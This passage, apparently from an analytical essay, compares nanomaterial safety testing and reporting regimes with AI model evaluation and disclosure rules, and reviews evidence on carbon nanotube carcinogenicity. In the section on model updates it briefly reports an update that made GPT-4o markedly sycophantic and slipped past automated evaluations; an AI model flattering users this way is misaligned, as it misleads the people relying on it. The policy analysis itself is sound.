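Matrix Insight's *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014) gave the European Commission an estimate of what such shortcuts might save under REACH. It put the cost of testing nanomaterials under the existing rules at €183 million. One option was to drop some tests and rely as far as possible on methods such as read-across. This would have saved €136.4 million, about three-quarters of the cost, but Matrix Insight warned that it increased the risk of missing hazards.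 The firm could not put a figure on the missed hazards because its assessment of health effects was mainly qualitative. It also stressed that the costs would depend on how many forms each nanomaterial had and how much read-across regulators allowed.

### How quickly AI models arrive

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If the company kept up this pace for a year, which it may not, *a* would be about 30 for Google alone.

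Thorough evaluation can take much longer than 12 days. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers had six months to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days for some later models. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

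A team that spends six months on each model has an *r* of 2, so Google's autumn pace would require 15 such teams. One team could keep up if it spent only a week on each model. Unless it greatly expands its testing staff, a company that releases models this often will have to rely on short tests, much as a laboratory with 265 nanomaterials and a small budget would rely on cell tests.

Outside reviews can arrive even later. METR published its first review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, about three months after the mid-July date the risk assessment applied to. It published the second in November, the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. METR may not have worked on the reviews for all of that time, so the delay doesn't show how much work they took.

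Money may be less of an obstacle in testing AI than it is in toxicology. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The experiments cost thousands of dollars, not counting the researchers' time, while a 90-day rat study costs nearly $750,000. Skilled evaluators and time before release are probably scarcer than money for computing. Automated testing could raise *r* a great deal if people can still check whether the results mean what they seem to.

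The backlog of untested AI models can also shrink when companies withdraw old models. If they withdraw *w* untested models a year, the backlog clears in *N*/(*r* + *w* − *a*) years. But people have already used those models, and nobody may ever learn how dangerous they were. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot recall the copies. Proposed compulsory waiting periods could lower *a* and give evaluators more time with each model.

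Counting models also understates the amount of testing needed. Other companies build products on a model, giving it their own instructions, tools and access to data. A model that is safe as a chatbot may be dangerous when it can send emails or run programs, so evaluators would ideally test these products too.

### What a new version inherits

When a company updates a model, evaluators can reuse their tasks and scoring methods, compare the results with the old version's, and check for weaknesses they already know about. Relying on the old results is a form of read-across, and it works better for some findings than for others. If the old version could help someone make a weapon, evaluators should assume that the new one can too unless they find otherwise. But the old version's failure at that task is weak evidence that a new version trained to be more capable will also fail.

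Good behaviour may not carry over either, because further training can change how a model responds in situations the developers did not consider. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, explains that the update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.

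The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. The Financial Times reported that companies often run safety tests on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends. OpenAI said its checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released. That may well be true, but it is an assumption, like the assumption that one carbon nanotube can represent the rest of its group.

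A company could save time by rerunning its quick tests after every update and repeating the long evaluations only when the quick results looked worrying. This would catch many problems, but it would not have caught the change in GPT-4o, because the quick results for that update looked good.

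## What producers tell regulators

A laboratory can test a sample of a nanomaterial for toxicity, but the test will not show how many people come into contact with the material. To estimate that, regulators need to know which companies make it, how much they sell and what their customers use it for, information that few companies had to report in the 2000s.

Suppose a country's manufacturers use 1,000 kilograms of silver nanoparticles a year. If 80 per cent goes into socks that lose half their silver in the wash, and the rest goes into plastic that loses 1 per cent, about 402 kilograms will escape. If the shares are reversed, only 108 kilograms will. A regulator therefore needs to know the total to make any estimate, and could still be wrong by a factor of nearly four without knowing the uses.

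Regulators also need companies' names so that someone can measure the air in their factories. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory tried to do this, but only four companies volunteered, according to JD Supra, and the laboratory warned readers not to generalise from so few. *Towards a Consensus View on Understanding Nanomaterials Hazards and Managing Exposure*, a 2013 review, found that scientists also still lacked adequate information on how much nanomaterial consumer products contained.

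### An inventory built on advertising

No government had a list of products containing nanomaterials, so PEN compiled one from manufacturers' claims. It began in 2005 as a document listing 54 products. When PEN put the inventory online in March 2006, it listed 212, while the federal government accepted a figure of about 80, according to *New Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory* from the Wilson Center, the Washington institute that housed PEN.

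The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN) listed a product if consumers could readily buy it, if its maker or someone else claimed that it contained nanomaterials, and if the claim seemed reasonable to PEN's staff, who did not test the products. *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015) gives totals of 580 products for 2007, 803 for 2008 and 1,015 for 2009. In April 2008 PEN estimated that three or four new products were reaching the market each week. Its director, David Rejeski, called the listed products just the tip of the iceberg, according to PEN's *New Nanotech Products Hitting the Market* (2008).

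Some products may not have belonged in the inventory. IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory* questioned whether every model of personal computer needed its own entry. According to *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*, Andrew Shao of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, said that many supplement makers used "nano" simply as a marketing tactic. Vance and Kuiken's team rebuilt the inventory and found that 71 per cent of its 1,814 products came with too little information to support the claim that they used nanomaterials. For 49 per cent, nobody had stated what the nanomaterial was.

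The inventory also missed many products because it could include only those advertised as using nanotechnology. Phones and computers contain chips with nanometre-sized parts, but their makers rarely mention this, so Vance and colleagues thought the inventory "grossly underrepresented" electronics. By 2011 Maynard had noticed companies dropping the word "nano" from packaging and websites, or replacing it with "micronized".

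The inventory counted too many products where "nano" attracted customers and too few where it might frighten them. These errors do not cancel out, so the total could rise or fall with fashions in advertising. The total also depended on how hard people looked for products. PEN's funding ran out and it added nothing after August 2009. When a new project resumed the search in 2012, it added 426 products in a year, some of which had probably been on sale for a while.

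Even a perfect list of products would not have measured exposure. Silver was the most commonly advertised nanomaterial, appearing in 24 per cent of the products, but world production of nanoscale silver was only 2 per cent of that of nanoscale titanium dioxide by weight. Researchers and government reports still relied on the inventory because there was little else. After the updates stopped, Rejeski said it was "a matter of the government not knowing."

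The lists have since grown much longer. The largest, the Nanotechnology Products Database, covers more than 10,860 products from 3,674 companies, according to *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*. But that study found that a comprehensive exposure assessment was almost impossible because necessary information was unavailable.

### Asking companies to volunteer

In September 2006, Britain's environment department, Defra, began a two-year Voluntary Reporting Scheme that asked companies for data on their nanomaterials. In a summary of its consultation, Defra (2009) said it wanted the data because it had too little evidence to tell whether existing rules covered the risks. It had sent its proposal to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering broadly supported the scheme, provided that it did not delay research. They agreed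 that it should start with free nanoparticles, which are not locked inside another material.

Six submissions arrived in the first half-year, four from industry and two from universities. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that Defra believed companies were preparing more. By May 2008 the total was only nine, and Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). The scheme closed that September with 11 submissions.

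The EPA spent longer preparing its own scheme. It held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. The basic part of the programme asked companies for information they already had, and an in-depth part asked them to help produce new test data on representative materials.

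By the July 2008 deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had replied to the basic part. By December, 29 had replied, describing 123 nanomaterials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Most submissions covered the materials' properties, uses and handling precautions, but very few included studies of their toxicity or of what happens to them in the environment. Four companies joined the in-depth part, all offering carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle.

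The table includes the final American total and an earlier Australian request, both from a 2010 review by GAO.

| Voluntary request | What the government wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2006 | Names, quantities and uses, but no toxicity data | 21 types of nanomaterial |
| UK, 2006 to 2008 | Identity, size, shape, uses and available toxicity data | 11 submissions |
| US basic part, from 2008 | Existing data on properties, hazards, exposure, uses and precautions | 31 companies, 132 nanomaterials |
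| US in-depth part, from 2008 | New test data | 4 companies by December 2008 |

The EPA compared the submissions with PEN's inventory and Nanowerk's database and identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions included 28 of them, but only 15 as commercial products rather than research materials. The EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the individual nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

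That estimate is rough because Nanowerk's database did not separate commercial materials from those sold only for research. The EPA therefore assumed that a chemical was commercially important if the database listed at least five forms of it. The EPA found 2,084 potential nanomaterials in the database, while Choi and Ramachandran had counted 265. The EPA treated a 10-nanometre and a 20-nanometre version of the same chemical as two materials, which probably explains much of the difference. Even if the EPA had overestimated the market several times over, companies would still have left most of it unreported.

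The EPA called the programme successful. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials in the OECD's testing programme and helped the EPA find several companies that should have notified it about their nanotubes or fullerenes under existing law. But the agency concluded from the response to the in-depth part that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily, and it began to consider compulsory rules. Jim Willis, who ran the EPA's chemical control division, told Schmidt that the response was pretty good for a voluntary programme but that hundreds of other nanomaterials were missing.

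Denison, of the Environmental Defense Fund, was more critical. More than three years earlier, companies, campaigners and others had urged the EPA to develop compulsory rules alongside any voluntary programme, and to limit the programme's basic part to six months. Denison complained that the EPA did neither. Developing compulsory rules might have brought in more volunteers, since a company that expects to have to report next year loses little by reporting now.

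### Why companies kept quiet

Companies had trade secrets to protect. A start-up may have little to sell except a particle of a certain size with a certain coating, and toxicologists need those details. The EPA let companies mark information as confidential, and many did. This may have encouraged some to take part, but it limited what the EPA could publish. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* objected that the submissions contained little safety data and that companies were keeping much of the rest from the public.

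They also had reason to fear being associated with a hazard. In late 2008 Continental Western Insurance Group announced that it would exclude nanotubes and nanotechnology from its coverage, according to an article in R&D World. David Hobson, who wrote the article, worked for a company that sold nanotechnology risk assessments and so had an interest in stressing the danger, but an insurer's refusal to cover nanotubes was a real disadvantage. An analyst at the investment firm Calvert told Schmidt that companies that did not use nanomaterials had begun telling their shareholders so. Sean Murdock of the NanoBusiness Alliance said campaigners' warnings discouraged companies from using nanotechnology openly.

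Companies that kept quiet faced no penalty. A company that reported bore the whole burden of reporting, while the entire industry benefited from better-informed regulation, including competitors that had reported nothing. Companies also had little incentive to investigate their own materials, because TSCA already required them to tell the EPA if they learned that a chemical presented a substantial risk, and a company that ran no tests had nothing to report.

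The companies that volunteered data to the EPA may not have been typical. Companies with reassuring data had more reason to submit it, and the EPA could not tell whether each participant had reported all its materials. A regulator that treated the submissions as a fair sample could easily have underestimated the risks.

Companies are still reluctant to tell regulators about their nanomaterials. In 2025 Cefas, a British government agency, surveyed suppliers of chemicals to the offshore industry about nanomaterials in their products. It received limited data and planned to email individual companies about what was missing, according to its *Nanomaterial survey follow up in 2026* (2026).

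### Making reports compulsory

Denison's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) describes how governments reacted to the British and American results. In January 2009 California wrote to several dozen companies, universities and laboratories that made or imported carbon nanotubes, and gave them a year to supply information on test methods and on how nanotubes behave in the environment. It received 22 responses, twice as many as Britain had received for all nanomaterials in two years. According to GAO, California published the responses and the names of the companies that had not replied. But it asked only for readily available data, and there was little of that for nanotubes.

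Canada moved more slowly. In early 2009 it planned to require a report from anyone who had made or imported more than 1 kilogram of a nanomaterial the year before. Schmidt described this as a law already in force, but GAO found in May 2010 that Canada had not implemented it and could not say when it would. Canada eventually carried out a compulsory survey in 2015, covering 206 listed nanomaterials and raising the threshold from the planned 1 kilogram to 100.

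Since 2013, France has required companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial to declare it every year. Companies that do not comply risk a fine of €3,000 plus €300 a day. The French government received about 3,400 declarations in the first year, covering roughly 500,000 tonnes. This is more than 100 times the National Research Council's estimate of world production of the main classes of nanomaterial in 2009. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, because the French total includes huge quantities of carbon black and silica. The declarations gave French officials information about quantities and uses that no voluntary scheme had provided. But in 2020 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, found much of the information too incomplete for assessing risks.

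In the United States, the EPA told GAO in 2010 that it would propose a reporting rule that December, but it did not issue the final rule until January 2017. Companies had until August 2018 to report the nanomaterials they already made or processed, along with the amounts, uses, exposure and any existing safety data. They must also report a new form at least 135 days before they start making it or within 30 days of deciding to make it, whichever is later.

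GAO warned in 2010 that an exemption for small companies would leave out many of the start-ups developing nanomaterials, and that the planned rule would not require regular updates. The final rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million. Most reports are still one-off, so an official reading a 2018 report today would not know whether the company now sells ten times as much.

In the European Union, REACH applied to nanomaterials from the start, but companies did not have to describe them separately from coarser forms of the same substance. Since January 2020 they have had to identify each nanoform, or group of similar ones, and supply safety data for it. In the following weeks the European Chemicals Agency complained that many had not done so. Companies must register a substance under REACH only if they make or import at least a tonne of it a year. Some of the people GAO interviewed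 feared that this threshold would exclude most nanomaterials.

| Compulsory rule | Who has to report | How often | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2009 | Makers and importers of carbon nanotubes | Once | One type of material, existing data only |
| France, since 2013 | Companies handling at least 100 grams a year | Every year | Incomplete data |
| Canada, 2015 | Makers and importers of over 100 kilograms of a listed nanomaterial | Once | Small quantities and unlisted materials |
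| US, 2017 | Makers and processors with sales of at least $11 million | Once for each form | Small companies, no regular updates |
| REACH, since 2020 | Makers and importers of at least a tonne a year | On registration, with updates | Anything below a tonne |

A small company importing 900 kilograms of nanoscale titanium dioxide a year would have to declare it in France but would not have to register it under REACH. If its sales were below $11 million, it would not have to report under the American rule either. A weight threshold also applies equally to loose particles and particles sealed inside a solid.

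Since July 2013, the European Union has required cosmetics companies to put the word "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in the list of ingredients, and to notify regulators about the product. A list compiled from those labels would include products whether or not companies thought the word would help sales.

### What AI companies volunteer

Regulators can find frontier model developers much more easily than the EPA could find nanomaterial makers. Lux Research thought up to 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials in 2009. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they announce each release, so outsiders soon notice if a safety report is missing.

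Finding out where people encounter the models is much harder, because thousands of other companies build them into products. A list based on advertising would have the same faults as PEN's. It would include companies that falsely claim to use AI, as did two investment advisers that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined a total of $400,000 in March 2024. It would also miss companies that use a model to screen job applicants or answer customers without mentioning it.

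Leading developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with a new frontier model. When these reports are voluntary, the company decides which models need one and which results to include. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, telling TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. The EPA had a similar problem, because companies may have reported only some of their nanomaterials. Readers also cannot easily judge what a published report leaves out, as METR found when it saw examples that Anthropic had omitted from its public risk report.

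The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

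The accord improves on the EPA's programme because an auditor inside a company could check whether its account was complete, while the EPA could read only what companies sent it. The accord also names its participants and sets near deadlines, so outsiders can soon see which companies have hired an auditor. But the companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The public will learn little from the audits unless someone publishes the findings. As with the nanomaterial schemes, a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

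### What the law requires of AI companies

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

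A large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers are therefore not free to stay silent, as nanomaterial companies were, though $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the penalty applies to. Companies can still remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The EPA's programme gave the public much less information about what companies had withheld.

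The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

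Under the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets if the Commission has enough experts to read the documents and notice what is missing. The French register shows that a regulator can receive thousands of compulsory declarations and still lack usable data.

Both laws use computing as a rough measure of danger, much as REACH uses weight. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the stricter European duties but would not be a frontier model in California. Computing will become a less reliable measure as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below its threshold if it judges the model capable enough, which makes the European limit less rigid than REACH's one-tonne threshold.

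Neither law requires companies to publish regular figures on how many people use a model, for what purposes, or in which other companies' products. A developer can see much of this when customers use the model through its own servers, but not when they download the weights and run the model themselves. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which outsiders could not otherwise observe. To learn how everyone else uses the models, regulators would still have to ask the companies, as the EPA did in 2008.

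## Carbon nanotubes from first warning to legal classification

On 1 May 2026, an EU law took effect classifying certain long multi-walled carbon nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens. Scientists had first compared nanotubes with asbestos in 1998, according to *What Lies Ahead for Nanotechnology?* (Stemp-Morlock, 2009). In the 28 years between, researchers had to find out whether the comparison was right, and officials had to decide how to respond.

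### Why some fibres cause cancer

In 1972 Stanton proposed that durable fibres of certain sizes cause cancer because of their shape, whatever they are made of. Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence that followed in their review of the carcinogenic potential of thick rigid and thin flexible multi-walled nanotubes. In 1986 Davis and colleagues had rats inhale either long or short fibres of the same type of asbestos. The long fibres caused lung tumours and two mesotheliomas, cancers of the lining around the lungs and abdominal organs, while the short fibres caused neither. Three years later McDonald and colleagues compared lung tissue from 78 people who had died of mesothelioma with tissue from 78 who had died of other causes. The risk of mesothelioma rose with the concentration of asbestos fibres longer than 8 micrometres.

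Length matters because immune cells called macrophages clear dust from the body by swallowing small particles and carrying them away, but they cannot stretch around a very long fibre. Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Chemistry World that the limit was about 20 micrometres, while Maynard put it at 15. According to Maynard's account in Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes*, the fibre pierces and kills the macrophage, and the dead cell triggers inflammation that attracts more macrophages, which die in the same way. If the fibre does not dissolve, this can go on for years, scarring the tissue and eventually causing tumours.

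To be dangerous, a fibre has to be thin enough to reach the deep lung, too long and stiff for a macrophage to swallow, and durable. Some carbon nanotubes meet all three conditions. Tubes with many walls tend to be straight and rigid, while those with few walls tend to bend and tangle into balls. Osmond McLeod and colleagues, in *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres*, found that nanotubes were generally durable, although some types broke down and may cause less inflammation.

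Rats remove long nanotubes from their lungs extremely slowly. Kasai and Fukushima (2023), in *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, fitted a formula to the removal rate. The formula implies that a rat would need about 274 years to halve the amount in the deepest part of its lungs. This extrapolates far beyond a rat's lifespan, but it suggests that most of the fibres stay there until the animal dies.

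### The 2008 mouse experiments

Toxicologists were putting nanotubes into rats' lungs by the mid-2000s, but they didn't directly test the comparison with asbestos until 2008. In May of that year, Craig Poland, Donaldson and colleagues, including Maynard, published an experiment in which they injected 50 micrograms of one of seven materials, or the carrier liquid alone, into the abdominal cavities of mice. They chose the abdominal cavity because its lining is the same kind of tissue as the chest lining, where asbestos causes mesothelioma. The table is based on a summary by the toxicologist Annette Santamaria.

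| Material injected | Long fibres present | Significant inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid alone | No | No |
| Carbon black, a powder of carbon nanoparticles | No | No |
| Short asbestos | No | No |
| Long asbestos | Yes | Yes |
| Tangled nanotubes (two samples) | None detected | No |
| Long nanotubes (two samples) | Yes | Yes |

The researchers killed some mice after 24 hours and others after seven days. They washed out the abdominal cavity and measured immune cells and protein in the fluid, both of which increase with inflammation. After seven days, they also examined the diaphragm for granulomas, which are lumps of immune cells that wall off material the body cannot remove. They looked for giant cells, which form when macrophages merge.

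Long asbestos and both samples of long nanotubes caused all of these changes. No other material did so to a significant extent, though one of three mice given a tangled sample developed a small granuloma. The researchers thought a few undetected long fibres might have caused it.

Carbon black is chemically similar to nanotubes but did not cause inflammation, which suggested that the fibres' shape was responsible. The two asbestos samples were the clearest test of length because they were the same mineral. The nanotubes that did no harm were tangled, so comparing the nanotube samples could not separate the effect of length from that of stiffness.

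The experiment could not show that nanotubes cause cancer, since it lasted only a week and no mouse developed a tumour. It also could not show whether nanotubes would travel from the lungs to the lining around them, because the mice did not inhale the nanotubes. It did not rule out other kinds of harm from short nanotubes.

A Japanese group led by Takagi had reported cancers a few months earlier. They injected mice with 3 milligrams of MWCNT-7, a long, stiff nanotube made by Mitsui. Within 180 days, 14 of 16 mice had mesothelioma, compared with 14 of 18 given asbestos and none given fullerenes. But the dose was 60 times the one used in Edinburgh, and the mice lacked one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Critics objected to both, and to how the group had prepared the particles.

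In 2012 Takagi's group answered the objection about dose by repeating the experiment with much less material. Mesothelioma developed in 19 of 20 mice given 300 micrograms, 17 of 20 given 30, and 5 of 20 given 3, a thousandth of the original dose. In 2009 Sakamoto's group had found mesothelioma in 6 of 7 ordinary rats after a single injection into the scrotum.

People drew different conclusions from the Edinburgh results. Anthony Seaton, a chest physician who co-wrote the paper, told Chemistry World that nanotubes resembling asbestos "should be treated as though they were asbestos". Steffi Friedrichs of the Nanotechnology Industries Association replied that glass wool had similar effects and that manufacturers already limited exposure. Maynard told Science News that regulators should assume long nanotubes were harmful until someone showed otherwise. The evidence justified precautions at work,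 but nobody yet knew how much a worker could safely inhale.

### From injection to inhalation

Researchers next tested whether nanotubes in the lungs could reach the surrounding lining. In 2013 Murphy and colleagues put 25 micrograms of nanotubes into mice's throats so that the animals breathed them in. Six weeks later the long, rigid tubes, but not the short or tangled ones, had inflamed and scarred the lining of the chest wall, where mesothelioma usually begins in people.

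In 2014 Sargent and colleagues tested whether inhaled MWCNT-7 promotes cancer. They gave some mice a chemical that starts tumours, exposed some to airborne nanotubes for three weeks, and waited 17 months. Lung tumours developed in 23 per cent of untreated mice, 27 per cent of those exposed only to nanotubes, 52 per cent of those given only the chemical and 90 per cent of those given both. Inhaled nanotubes therefore seemed to help existing damage turn into tumours, but the experiment did not show that they could cause cancer on their own.

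Two years later, Kasai, Umeda and colleagues provided that evidence in *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* (2016). They had first built a machine that kept the nanotubes separate in the air and run studies lasting six hours, two weeks and 13 weeks. Then they exposed groups of 50 male and 50 female rats to MWCNT-7 for six hours a day, five days a week, for 104 weeks.

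| Nanotubes in the air (milligrams per cubic metre) | Males with lung cancer | Females with lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |

The increases were statistically significant in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. But no rat developed mesothelioma of the chest lining, the disease that had prompted the comparison with asbestos.

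Later studies suggest that Kasai's rats may not have lived long enough to develop mesothelioma. In 2019 Numano and colleagues put 1.5 milligrams of MWCNT-7 into rats' windpipes over 12 weeks, and 18 of 19 developed the disease. Hojo and colleagues (2022), in *Two-year intermittent exposure of a multiwalled carbon nanotube by intratracheal instillation*, spread a similar total over two years. Of the 28 rats in their high-dose group, 12 developed mesothelioma and nine developed lung tumours. Fibres given early had more time to reach the lining and cause cancer there. Ahmed and colleagues think that Kasai's rats might have developed mesothelioma if they had lived another year, but nobody can test that.

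The fibre theory predicts that thin, tangled nanotubes should be much safer than straight ones, and strong evidence supports this for mesothelioma. In 2018 Sakamoto and colleagues injected rats with seven types of nanotube. All 51 rats given straight tubes developed mesothelioma, compared with two of the 41 given tangled ones, and the researchers thought those two cases had arisen spontaneously.

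Lung cancer may be different. In 2020 Saleh and colleagues put 1 milligram of nanotubes or asbestos into rats' lungs. Lung tumours developed in seven rats given thin, tangled tubes, four given thick, rigid ones and three given asbestos, compared with one given only the carrier liquid. These numbers are small, and the rats received the material in eight concentrated doses instead of inhaling it gradually. Pauluhn had argued in 2010 that thin tubes damage rats' lungs mainly by overloading them until they can no longer clear the material. If so, lower exposures may do little harm. Still, the results weaken the assumption that tangled nanotubes are safe to inhale.

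### An exposure limit and a study of workers

In 2010 NIOSH proposed limiting American workers' exposure to 7 micrograms of nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2013), it chose that number because its measuring method could not reliably detect less. NIOSH acknowledged that a lifetime of exposure at this level could still cause early lung damage. On 24 April 2013 it recommended a limit of 1 microgram instead, citing the health risks and improvements in measurement. At that limit, a room with 50 cubic metres of air would contain no more than 50 micrograms of nanotubes, the amount injected into each mouse in Edinburgh.

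NIOSH's *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* (2013) based the limit on inflammation and scarring in animals, not on cancer. In the long-term inhalation study three years later, lung cancer did not increase significantly at the lowest concentration, which was 20 times this limit, but it did in males at 200 times the limit. This is reassuring, but a study with 50 rats of each sex per group could easily miss a small increase in risk. The limit is also only a recommendation, which employers can ignore unless OSHA makes it law.

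Between December 2012 and September 2014, NIOSH researchers studied 108 workers at 12 American sites that made or used carbon nanotubes or nanofibres, which are similar but usually thicker. They sampled the air each person breathed, tested their lungs and blood, and asked about their health. Exposure was generally low, and only seven workers were exposed above the recommended limit. The researchers found nanotubes or nanofibres in the sputum of 16 of the 90 workers who gave samples, so the material was getting into some people's airways.

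The researchers found no link between exposure and poorer lung function. Workers with higher exposure or more years on the job were more likely to report new respiratory allergies, and those with higher exposure also had faster resting heart rates. They cautioned that nanotubes might not be the cause. The study had compared many measures of exposure with many measures of health, so some associations could have arisen by chance.

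The study could not have shown whether the materials cause cancer. Participants had worked with them for an average of four years, but diseases caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear. Most sites used tangled tubes, not the rigid type that had caused mesothelioma in animals. Workers who became ill might also have left their jobs before the researchers arrived.

### One nanotube or a whole class

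In October 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, asked 21 experts from ten countries to assess carbon nanotubes. They classified MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC's *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017) lists every other carbon nanotube as "not classifiable", which means the evidence was insufficient, not that the material was safe.

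The experts had no data on cancer in people, and they thought the results for different nanotubes were too inconsistent to generalise from one to another. At the same meeting they classified another manufactured fibre, silicon carbide whiskers, as "probably" carcinogenic, one category higher than MWCNT-7. They had no human cancer data for the whiskers either, but most of them gave weight to the whiskers' physical resemblance to asbestos, so the classifications depended partly on their judgement of how much shape should count.

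IARC has been slow to revisit its 2014 classification. In 2019 its advisers made a new review of multi-walled nanotubes a high priority, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In January 2025 the classification had not changed, and Ahmed and colleagues were still asking for a new review. One of those colleagues, Hiroyuki Tsuda, had been among the experts who made the classification.

European regulators generalised across brands. Germany's occupational safety institute proposed classifying multi-walled tubes by their dimensions. The proposal covered tubes at least 5 micrometres long and from 30 nanometres to just under 3 micrometres in diameter, if their length was more than three times their diameter. It excluded thinner tubes on the assumption that they tangle. According to JD Supra, the institute noted that the evidence against thinner tubes causing mesothelioma came only from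 tubes averaging 15 nanometres in diameter.

Public comments closed on 3 September 2021, and the European Chemicals Agency announced its expert committee's opinion in March 2022. The European Commission published the classification on 30 September 2024, and it applied from 1 May 2026. Suppliers must now warn that these tubes may cause cancer if inhaled and that repeated exposure damages the lungs. The Nanotechnology Industries Association gives the category as 1B, for substances that regulators presume, mainly from animal evidence, to cause cancer in people.

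Some companies argued that nanotubes vary too much for a single rule. JBCE made this case on behalf of more than 95 Japanese multinationals in its *Proposal for appropriate geometric criteria and harmonized classification of MWC(N)T* (2023). It argued that many tubes are coiled or flexible, that tubes longer than 50 micrometres do not reach the deep lung, and that tubes thicker than 150 nanometres are less toxic. It asked the EU to classify only MWCNT-7, in the weaker category of suspected carcinogens, and to declare all other multi-walled tubes not carcinogenic.

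The companies were right that nanotubes differ. *Understanding the Broad Class of Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (Erdely, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) compared nine materials, eight of them made or handled by American companies, and found that they were not equally toxic. In a 2011 experiment by Nagai and colleagues, 1 milligram of tubes about 50 nanometres thick caused mesothelioma in all 13 rats, while the same mass of tubes about 145 nanometres thick caused it in 5 of 29.

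But the evidence also implicates tubes other than MWCNT-7. In Sakamoto's 2018 experiment, every rat injected with any of four types of straight tube developed mesothelioma, and at most one of those types could have been MWCNT-7. One of the four averaged 177 nanometres in diameter, well above JBCE's limit.

JBCE also wanted the limits to apply to a material's average dimensions. This would create a loophole, because Erdely and colleagues found that even a small percentage of longer, thicker tubes could change a material's toxicity. JBCE noted that household bleach can destroy nanotubes. That may help companies clean waste water and work clothes, but it does not show that lungs can break the tubes down.

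The Nanotechnology Industries Association, which had wanted the 2008 results verified, now supports the classification but is trying to narrow additional restrictions that the EU is considering under REACH. In comments to the Commission, it proposed limiting the restrictions to fibres from 5 to just under 100 micrometres long, because people are unlikely to inhale longer ones deeply. This argument about long tubes is better suited to a restriction, which is meant to reduce exposure, than to a classification, which describes a hazard.

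The rule could still be too narrow. If thin, tangled tubes do cause lung cancer, its lower limit of 30 nanometres excludes some of the materials workers are most likely to handle.

### The Massachusetts petition

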